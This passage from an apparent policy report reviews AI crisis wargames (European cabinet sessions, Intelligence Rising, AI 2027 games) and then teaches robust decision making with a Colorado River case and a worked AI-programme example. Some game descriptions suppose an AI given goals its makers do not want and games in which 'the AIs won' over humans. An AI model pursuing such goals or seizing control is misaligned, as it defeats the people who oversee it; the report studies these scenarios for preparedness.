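Three sessions in Europe come closer to the position of the mid-sized country. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in which 15 to 20 senior officials at a time played cabinet ministers in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In the scenario, criminals are using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The players' own government has funded FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company means admitting a mistake and damaging a national champion.

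In the first turn, ministers can at least put pressure on the developer. That pressure no longer helps in the second turn, when a rival releases an open-weight model with the same abilities and few safeguards. All three sessions included this second turn, so none shows how far ministers could have got with the developer if no rival had appeared.

The officials spent much of their time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis. They wanted governments to agree on thresholds beforehand, which would be useful whatever happened in the second turn. They also wanted an independent way to check what an AI model can do. Players in "Two Moonshots" and "Robot Insurgency" had asked for much the same thing, although one crisis began with a Chinese research programme and the other with an attack in Los Angeles. A need that players raise in such different scenarios is a better guide to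 spending than one they raise in only one scenario.

In spring 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, held a one-day exercise with the think tank CIGI that tried to cover several futures. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* explores a range of futures and recommends that governments deal with the most challenging ones immediately, though it describes its findings as preliminary. A day is enough for officials to survey several scenarios, but not to run each one repeatedly and compare what different groups decide.

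### Intelligence Rising

Researchers from Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State universities developed the game Intelligence Rising from an exercise that began in 2018. Teams play governments and AI companies that are all trying to build radically transformative AI. According to *Intelligence Rising*, a page from the Cambridge research centre CSER, the game is meant to let decision-makers test their assumptions and has five versions, including an online role-play and a board game.

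In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) draw lessons from 43 games. They report that races were destabilising and that cooperation between countries was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. Players often reached international agreements, but these were fragile.

The lessons from the 43 games come from interviews with the game's three lead facilitators. Their experience is useful for identifying strategies that players tend to overlook. But if facilitators believe that a chip ban makes war more likely, they may rule that way in many games and then see crises follow chip bans. The games also all assume that every team wants to build the technology.

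Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) nevertheless reported that the project "validates growing alarm" about runaway competition leading to the reckless use of unsafe technology. The games can illustrate that worry and may help players understand it, but to support it as a claim about the world, the organisers would need to show that races still end badly under other moderators and rules.

### The AI 2027 games

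While writing AI 2027, the AI Futures Project used a tabletop game that it says proved "surprisingly popular". Each 30-minute round covers a few months. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes playing the AI system. The player begins by rolling dice to select the AI's goals from a range that includes some its makers would want and some they would not.

Rolling dice for the AI's goals is a good way to handle uncertainty about them. If the organisers wrote a treacherous AI into every opening, players would learn only how to deal with treachery. Organisers could also compare how many games ended under different AI goals. Adler points out that even with random goals, a human player's plans are probably worse than those a superintelligence would make.

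The project has also changed the governments' roles. In one game, the American government was much more competent and more worried about AI than the organisers expect it to be, and it led an agreement to pause, as in Plan A. In another, China had that role and also refused to accept American dominance. Someone who played in both reported that the humans won easily in the first and the AIs won easily in the second. China had fewer chips and less influence, and could not persuade even economic partners such as Brazil to back its proposal, because they were afraid to oppose the United States.

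This pair of games is unusually informative because it moved one role from one government to the other. It suggests that a pause depends heavily on which government wants it. But each version was played only once, so the players' skill or the AI's goals could also explain the difference. The China game started only about nine months before superintelligence, and Daniel Kokotajlo thought China could have played more boldly. Starting two years earlier would have given China more time to find partners.

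Sentient Futures, a group concerned with animals and AI, adapted the same game. Its *AGI Animals Wargame* reports that the group ran the original once to learn the mechanics, then wrote a new opening about animal welfare and revised it again for 19 players in Warsaw in September 2025. The players included animal advocates and food companies, but moves by the great powers still overrode their aims. This may be because the group changed the opening but kept governments and leading AI companies among the roles.

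Games that borrow from AI 2027 can't provide independent support for it. If teams race in Contrary Research's game, they are partly acting out the scenario they were given.

### What repeated runs can show

| Exercise | Runs reported | Players | Openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | 43 by July 2024 | 12 in the Paris game | One premise, several versions |
| Two Moonshots | 6 | 10 to 16 per run | One |
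| Robot Insurgency | 4 | 50 in total | One, with small changes |
| Viral Uplift (the escaped virus) | 10 | 119 in total | One |
| European sessions | 3 | 15 to 20 per session | One |
| Red Kraken | 1 | Members of two House committees and an AI agent | One |
| AI Futures Project | About 25 before AI 2027, then more | Varied | Several |
| AGI Animals Wargame | 3 | 19 in Warsaw | Two, one of them revised |

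A single run can show that something is possible or expose a gap in knowledge, even if the group playing it isn't typical. If one group of experienced officials nearly attacks the wrong country, a real government might do so too. In "Robot Insurgency", players realised that they didn't know which infrastructure to unplug first.

Running the same scenario again shows how much the result depends on the players. Suppose 14 of 20 groups choose to race after an opening in which China has stolen a model. To find out whether the theft influenced them, the organisers also need to run the game without it. If 14 of 20 groups still race, the theft made no visible difference. If only six do, it probably mattered. Another hundred runs with the theft would give a more precise estimate of how often groups race after it, but wouldn't show whether the theft was the reason.

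The second opening should be identical except for the theft, and the organisers should assign groups to the two openings at random. In RAND's four runs of "Robot Insurgency", for example, the third group had nine junior analysts and no current or former senior officials, while the fourth had three senior officials and eight government staff. If those two groups had also faced different openings, nobody could have separated the effect of the opening from the effect of experience.

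Having few groups also makes it hard to tell an opening's effect from chance. If seven of ten groups race under one opening and three of ten under the other, dividing those 20 groups at random would produce a gap at least that wide about 18% of the time, even if the opening made no difference. With 14 of 20 against 6 of 20, the figure falls to about 3%. Each group counts as one observation because people in the same room influence one another, so the 119 people in the virus exercises provide only ten observations of how a group decides.

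Forty sessions of two hours each would be expensive for a mid-sized country but are well within the scale of RAND's programme. Smith and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they might later analyse trends across scenarios, and Girven promised an eventual synthesis. Comparing the existing scenarios would help identify recurring needs. It would be less useful for finding what causes a race, because a Chinese AGI programme and an escaped virus differ in too many ways. RAND could learn more about the causes by running "Robot Insurgency" with a different culprit in each version.

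An agent like CSIS's could play far more games than people can, so organisers could use it to find out which details of a starting scenario change the result, then test those details on officials. However, officials might react to quite different details than the agent does.

### Exercises as training

Most organisers would reply that they are not running experiments. Girven describes the aim of RAND's exercises as "not prediction but preparedness", meaning that players learn which decisions, abilities and plans a crisis would require. On this view, it doesn't matter much whether the starting scenario is likely or whether another would have led to a different decision. For example, officials might discover that they can't shut down a fleet of hijacked vehicles, which is a problem they can act on.

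That is a good answer for exercises that produce lists of gaps. It also fits what the players in "Robot Insurgency" called "no-regret" responses, which made sense whoever was responsible, such as better defending critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. It is a weaker answer when organisers recommend policies. CSIS wants Congress to test bills against an AI opponent while drafting them. A bill that does well against an opponent that can only attack might do badly against one that would negotiate.

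The starting scenario also matters for training. Sarma and colleagues argue that planning for harder scenarios often produces tools that also work in easier ones. This is plausible for hospital generators and backup computers, but less so for the choice between confronting China and cooperating with it, because preparing for one can get in the way of the other. Officials who rehearse only Chinese attacks may become quicker to blame China, much as the freight experts moved towards whatever suited the single scenario they had studied.

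The mid-sized country could reduce that risk without running an experiment. Its officials could rehearse the same hospital shutdown twice, once caused by a foreign government and once by a faulty update from the American supplier, and learn the cause only at the end. Either way, they would have to keep patients alive for the first three days, but they would need to call different people on the first morning.

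## Building a scenario set for a decision about AI

Before the ministers could rehearse a hospital shutdown with two different causes, their advisers would have to decide which causes are worth rehearsing. Robust decision making, a method developed largely at RAND, starts with a proposed plan rather than a description of the future. Analysts test the plan in many simulated futures, find the conditions under which it fails, and use those conditions as the scenarios.

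### Letting failures define the scenarios

In *Scenarios Emergent!*, Robert Lempert (2017), who helped develop the method, describes this as running the analysis backwards. Planners usually try to agree on what the future will be like before they choose what to do. Officials who disagree about when superintelligence will arrive may never get past that stage, but they can still agree on what would ruin a particular plan. The method has four steps:

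1. Describe the plan and say what would count as failure.
2. Use a computer model to try the plan in hundreds or thousands of futures.
3. Search the results for the conditions that best separate failures from successes. This step is called scenario discovery.
4. Change the plan to cope with those conditions, and test it again.

Morphological analysis removes futures that contradict themselves, whereas scenario discovery picks out the ones that matter to a decision.

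Suppose the ministers plan to buy computers for open-weight models only when the American government gives notice that access to its companies' models will end. The plan fails if the notice runs out before the computers arrive. The advisers try every combination of one to ten months' notice and one to ten months' delivery time, and the plan fails in 45 of these 100 futures.

The most widely used search algorithm is the Patient Rule Induction Method, or PRIM. As ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel (2026) explain in *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery*, it starts with all the futures and repeatedly peels away a thin slice, choosing the one whose removal most concentrates the failures in what remains. Here it might first remove the ten futures in which delivery takes one month. The plan never fails in those, so removing them raises the share of failures from 45% to 50%.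 Then removing the futures with ten months' notice raises it to 56%. After peeling, the algorithm checks whether adding any slices back would improve the result. It ends with a "box", a range of values for each factor that matters.

Analysts judge a box by its coverage, which is the share of all failures that fall inside it, and its density, which is the share of futures inside it that are failures.

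| Condition | Futures included | Failures included | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery takes at least 6 months, notice is 5 months or less | 25 | 25 | 56% | 100% |
| Delivery takes at least 4 months, notice is 7 months or less | 49 | 39 | 87% | 80% |
| Delivery takes longer than the notice | 45 | 45 | 100% | 100% |

The narrow box misses 20 failures. The wider one misses six, but it includes ten futures in which the plan works. PRIM can't find the perfect rule in the last row by itself, because it sets a separate range for each factor and this rule compares two factors. An analyst would have to add the difference between delivery time and notice as a separate factor.

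A good box also has to be simple enough to explain. *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, an EMA Workbench tutorial, uses 882 simulations from an earlier study of a renewable energy policy, 89 of which are cases of interest. The first box contains 45 simulations, all of them cases of interest, so its density is 100% and its coverage is 51%. But it sets limits on six factors, which is too many for most ministers to remember.

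In two experiments, Parker and colleagues tested how people react to scenarios found this way. Users preferred scenarios that combined several factors into one measure, because these were simpler and more accurate, but mainly when the factors were similar in kind. Delivery time and notice are similar, since both are lengths of time, but the price of chips and the number of countries in a treaty probably are not.

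The team also interviewed experts, who found traditional scenarios easier to understand and most useful for deciding what a study should cover. They thought the computer-derived ones contained more relevant information and were more useful for choosing between options. This supports using the two kinds at different stages. However, the study measured what people preferred and found useful. Goodwin's students also rated their scenarios useful, but made worse forecasts with them.

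### The Colorado River

The best-documented use of the method is a 2012 study of the Colorado River, which seven American states and Mexico share. The US Bureau of Reclamation, which runs the river's big dams, worked with the states and RAND to test the existing management plan in 24,000 futures. According to Lempert's *Modeling Uncertainty in IAV* (2016), the futures combined river flows, water demand and the behaviour of future decision-makers, and the study tracked 26 measures of performance.

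Whether the plan failed depended mostly on the river's average flow over 50 years and its flow in the driest eight years. The study therefore ended with two axes, like a textbook scenario grid, but the analysts found them by testing a plan instead of asking a workshop to vote. *New Colorado River Basin Study Examines Tremendous Challenges of the Coming 50 Years* (Groves, Fischbach and Bloom, 2012) reports that saving water in cities and on farms and desalinating groundwater were consistently effective. In the driest scenario, though, even strategies designed to adapt over time failed.

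The Bureau of Reclamation has since used the method for a real decision about how to operate the reservoirs after 2026. Its *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026) explains that the Bureau tested each alternative in 1,200 futures, which combined 400 sequences of river flow with three starting levels for the reservoirs. The Bureau ranked the alternatives by the percentage of futures in which they met a goal, such as keeping Lake Powell above 3,500 feet in every month until 2060. The dam can't generate power when the lake is below 3,490 feet.

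One alternative, "Supply Driven", would probably miss that goal if the river averaged less than 11.9 million acre-feet a year over ten years. It averaged 11.8 million during the recent drought, from 2012 to 2021, so the plan would probably fail if a similar drought occurred. That is useful to know even if people can't agree on how likely such a drought is.

The Bureau also put a version of the tool online, where people could design and test their own strategies. By November 2025, it had 791 registered users, who had created 356 strategies. The Bureau says the tool played a major role in shaping one of the official alternatives. Few claims about Shell's scenarios connect them so directly to an option that decision-makers then considered.

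But the analysis did not bring the seven states to an agreement. Although the method can show where each plan fails, the states still have to decide who gives up water. The Bureau published its draft in January 2026 without a deal, and Aspen Journalism's *Colorado River experts say some management options don't go far enough* (2026) reported complaints that the cuts were too shallow in some scenarios. The Bureau published the *Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations Final EIS* in July.

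### What AI planners can't simulate

The Colorado analysts had decades of flow records and a river model that the Bureau already used. Lempert says such studies often rely on local models that their users trust. Still, when someone asked the planning director of a large Californian water agency whether he trusted its climate models, he said he didn't necessarily, but he did trust its contingency plans.

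No comparable model exists for AI. Nobody can enter an American export rule, the quality of open-weight models and a country's budget, and get a believable estimate of how many hospitals will lose their systems. Peter Johnson found flaws in the AI Futures Project's timelines model, but even a timelines model without those flaws would not predict how faster progress affects a hospital in a mid-sized country.

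Advisers could write such a model anyway and run it 24,000 times. But if they assumed that powerful open-weight models usually lead to major cyberattacks, the search would show the government's plan failing when open-weight models are powerful, perhaps with a density of 80%. That figure would come from the advisers' assumption, and ministers could easily mistake it for a finding about the world. The advisers also couldn't offer a threshold as informative as 11.9 million acre-feet.

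*Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* proposes building software models of the parts of the problem that interest many AI governance organisations. Several competing models would be safer than one, since a plan that fails in all of them doesn't fail because of one team's assumptions. Planners can already model some smaller parts well. For example, a supplier can document its delivery times, and the health ministry knows how many hospitals its trainers can prepare in a month.

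For the larger questions, ministers can still start from a plan and look for conditions that would make it fail. They have to score a few futures by hand, then check which changes to the scores or assumptions would lead them to choose differently.

### A worked example

Suppose the ministers have money for one large AI programme in 2027. They could oversee the leading developers by hiring inspectors and negotiating agreements with the companies. They could instead invest in general resilience, so that hospitals, power grids and other services can cope with many kinds of failure, or they could wait. RAND's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that resilience should be a core part of national AI strategy.

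The advisers combine two uncertainties that the country can't control: whether AI develops quickly or slowly, and whether development stays concentrated in a few companies or spreads among many groups. They score each option out of 100, and the scores here are invented.

| Option | Fast, concentrated | Slow, concentrated | Fast, dispersed | Slow, dispersed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversee leading developers | 90 | 70 | 10 | 40 |
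| General resilience | 60 | 55 | 70 | 65 |
| Wait | 0 | 80 | 0 | 80 |

Oversight works well when there are only a few developers. Inspectors can do much less about models that anyone can download and change, especially if better ones appear every few months. Resilience helps in every future. Waiting saves money if progress is slow, but leaves the country unprepared if it is fast.

The next table turns the scores into regrets. In the fast, dispersed future, for example, the best score is 70, so oversight has a regret of 70 − 10 = 60.

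| Option | Fast, concentrated | Slow, concentrated | Fast, dispersed | Slow, dispersed | Largest in first two | Largest in all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversee leading developers | 0 | 10 | 60 | 40 | 10 | 60 |
| General resilience | 30 | 25 | 0 | 15 | 30 | 30 |
| Wait | 90 | 0 | 70 | 0 | 90 | 90 |

If the advisers present only the first two futures, a minister who wants the smallest possible regret will choose oversight. If they present all four, the same minister will choose resilience, even though the scores haven't changed. The shorter set varies only the speed of progress and assumes that a few companies will stay in control, as AI 2027 does.

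The four futures form six possible pairs, four of which also favour resilience. The two misleading pairs are the concentrated futures, which favour oversight, and the slow futures, which favour waiting. In both, the advisers have held constant a factor that could change the decision.

The ministers should also ask how wrong the scores would have to be to change the result. With all four futures included, oversight would need to score more than 40 in the fast, dispersed future and more than 50 in the slow, dispersed one to have a smaller maximum regret than resilience. The advisers can then investigate how much inspectors could achieve if there were hundreds of developers. Points mean little to a finance ministry, so it may help to express regret as an equivalent cost, as Ram (2012) proposes.

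Choosing by maximum regret has a serious weakness, which is that an unlikely future counts as much as a likely one. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, whether or not development disperses. Oversight then averages 80 in the concentrated futures and 25 in the dispersed ones, while resilience averages 57.5 and 67.5. If *d* is the probability of dispersal, the expected scores are:

- **Oversight:** 80 − 55*d*
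- **Resilience:** 57.5 + 10*d*

Oversight and resilience score equally when the probability of dispersal, *d*, is 22.5 ÷ 65, or about 35%. Ministers who think dispersal has a 20% chance should prefer oversight, by 69 to 59.5. Those who think it has a 50% chance should prefer resilience, by 62.5 to 52.5.

The threshold stays between 33% and 38% whatever probability the ministers give to fast progress, so they could stop arguing about speed if they only had to choose between oversight and resilience. But speed matters if they can also wait. If fast progress has only a 20% chance, waiting has the highest expected score whenever the chance of dispersal is between 25% and 80%.

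These figures assume that speed and dispersal are independent. If every concentrated future were fast and every dispersed one slow, the threshold would rise to 55%. Advisers who think speed and dispersal are linked should say so before calculating.

Finally, the ministers can use the results to design a better option. If they spend a quarter of the money on oversight and the rest on resilience, and the scores combine in the same proportions, the four regrets become 22.5, 21.25, 15 and 21.25. The largest of these is lower than the largest regret for any of the original options. The combination might do worse in practice if a small inspectorate is too weak to influence the companies, so the advisers would need to score it separately.

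### Turning the example into a procedure

No experiment has tested the whole procedure below, and the support for its steps varies.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Fix the decision first | Judgement and experience on the Colorado River |
| Separate the country's choices from outside events | Logic |
| Vary more than one factor | Logic and the record of past scenarios |
| Rotate people through the scenarios | Indirect evidence from experiments |
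| Add a wanted future after testing | Judgement, prompted by experiments on optimism |
| Set triggers | Judgement |
| Record forecasts | Good evidence for short-term questions, little for distant ones |

The ministers should begin by writing down the decision, its deadline, the options and what would count as failure. They should also write down what their current plan assumes about the future. Ramirez, Lang and colleagues call these unspoken assumptions a "ghost scenario" in *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*. At Fazer, a Finnish food company, planners interviewed senior managers and found 15 shared assumptions, many about the supply of raw materials. The ministers might find that everyone has assumed the best AI models will always come from a few companies.

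Next, the advisers should sort the variables into options and outside events. For the mid-sized country, dispersal is an outside event. American officials might be able to restrict the release of model weights, so they would need a different table.

To choose the factors, each adviser could spend half an hour alone listing events that would ruin each option. Andrew Parker, the psychologist who led the 2015 study of scenario discovery, warned in a talk that groups tend to produce fewer ideas than their members would on their own, and recommended combining individual lists before discussing them (Maven's Notebook, *Considering the Role of Individual Cognition When Using Scenarios*). The advisers can then keep the factors that change which option is best and hold the others constant. Two factors may be enough, but only if the advisers have looked for a third that would reverse the choice.

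Phadnis and colleagues found that freight experts were swayed by the one scenario they had examined, and Newby-Clark found that students were swayed by the first one they wrote. This suggests that people should work through every scenario and that they shouldn't all start with the same one. Four teams could each start with a different scenario, score the options in it, and move to the next until every team has covered all four. If the team that started with the fast, concentrated scenario still scores oversight higher than the other teams do, the ministers will know that the order influenced the scores. Nobody appears to have tested whether rotation leads to better decisions than reading all the scenarios together.

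Describing a wanted future is most useful after the ministers have chosen an option. If they describe it earlier, they may become attached to the option that leads there and score the others less fairly. Suppose they choose resilience and want all 400 hospitals to pass the three-day test by the end of 2030. If they approve the programme at the start of July 2027, hiring will take nine months and training, at ten hospitals a month, another 40, so the last hospital will be ready at the end of July 2031. To meet the deadline, they would need enough trainers to prepare 13 hospitals a month. Another department should check those estimates.

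Each trigger needs a person who watches for it and an action that can be finished in time. The ministers might agree to review the split between oversight and resilience if the best open-weight model comes within six months of the best closed one. Training hospital staff takes four years, so the ministers can't wait for a trigger before starting. They could delay buying backup computers until a trigger occurs, but only if it is likely to occur at least six months before the hospitals need the computers.

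The Colorado study shows how triggers can fit into a long plan. In one pathway that Lempert describes, planners prepare for moderately low river flows until 2040, finding 1.9 million acre-feet of water by 2030 and 3.1 million by 2040. If the river and the climate forecasts look worse by then, they switch to preparing for a drier scenario. This approach avoids paying for the worst case immediately, but it works only if the first steps are useful in both scenarios.

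The advisers should record their forecasts after scoring the options, since Gong and colleagues found that people who saw scenarios chose robust strategies more often than people who saw probabilities. Each adviser would privately estimate the chance that development disperses by 2030. If the estimates range from 10% to 60%, they fall on both sides of the 35% threshold, so the disagreement affects the choice between resilience and oversight. If they range from 50% to 80%, the advisers still disagree, but all of them should favour resilience. Asking them a cluster of shorter-term questions about open-weight models would help the ministers judge whose estimates to trust.

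### Using AI to build the scenarios

AI can speed up much of this work. Ramirez and colleagues describe how Fazer and the British insurer Unum used language models to find evidence for and against their assumptions and to turn workshop notes into stories. They estimate that AI cut the time needed to produce the stories and videos by 50% at Fazer and 40% at Unum. These figures cover only part of the process, and two of the four authors work at these companies. But the work dates from 2024 and 2025, and today's models are far more capable.

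The article doesn't show that the scenarios were better or led to better decisions. Unum's executives found three-minute AI videos of life in 2040 easier to discuss than written scenarios. But with AI, it is also easy to add the kind of vivid detail that makes a future seem more likely than it is. If the ministers use videos, they should commission one of similar quality for every scenario, including the dull ones.

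Both companies checked what the models produced. Fazer asked outside experts to review the scenario descriptions, and Unum's staff went back to the original sources. The ministers would also need to check the scores, because a language model can fill in a table of payoffs in seconds and generate a convincing reason for every number. A safer use would be for the officials to list how each option could fail, then ask several models the same question. They could then investigate any failure they had missed and decide whether it changes the choice.
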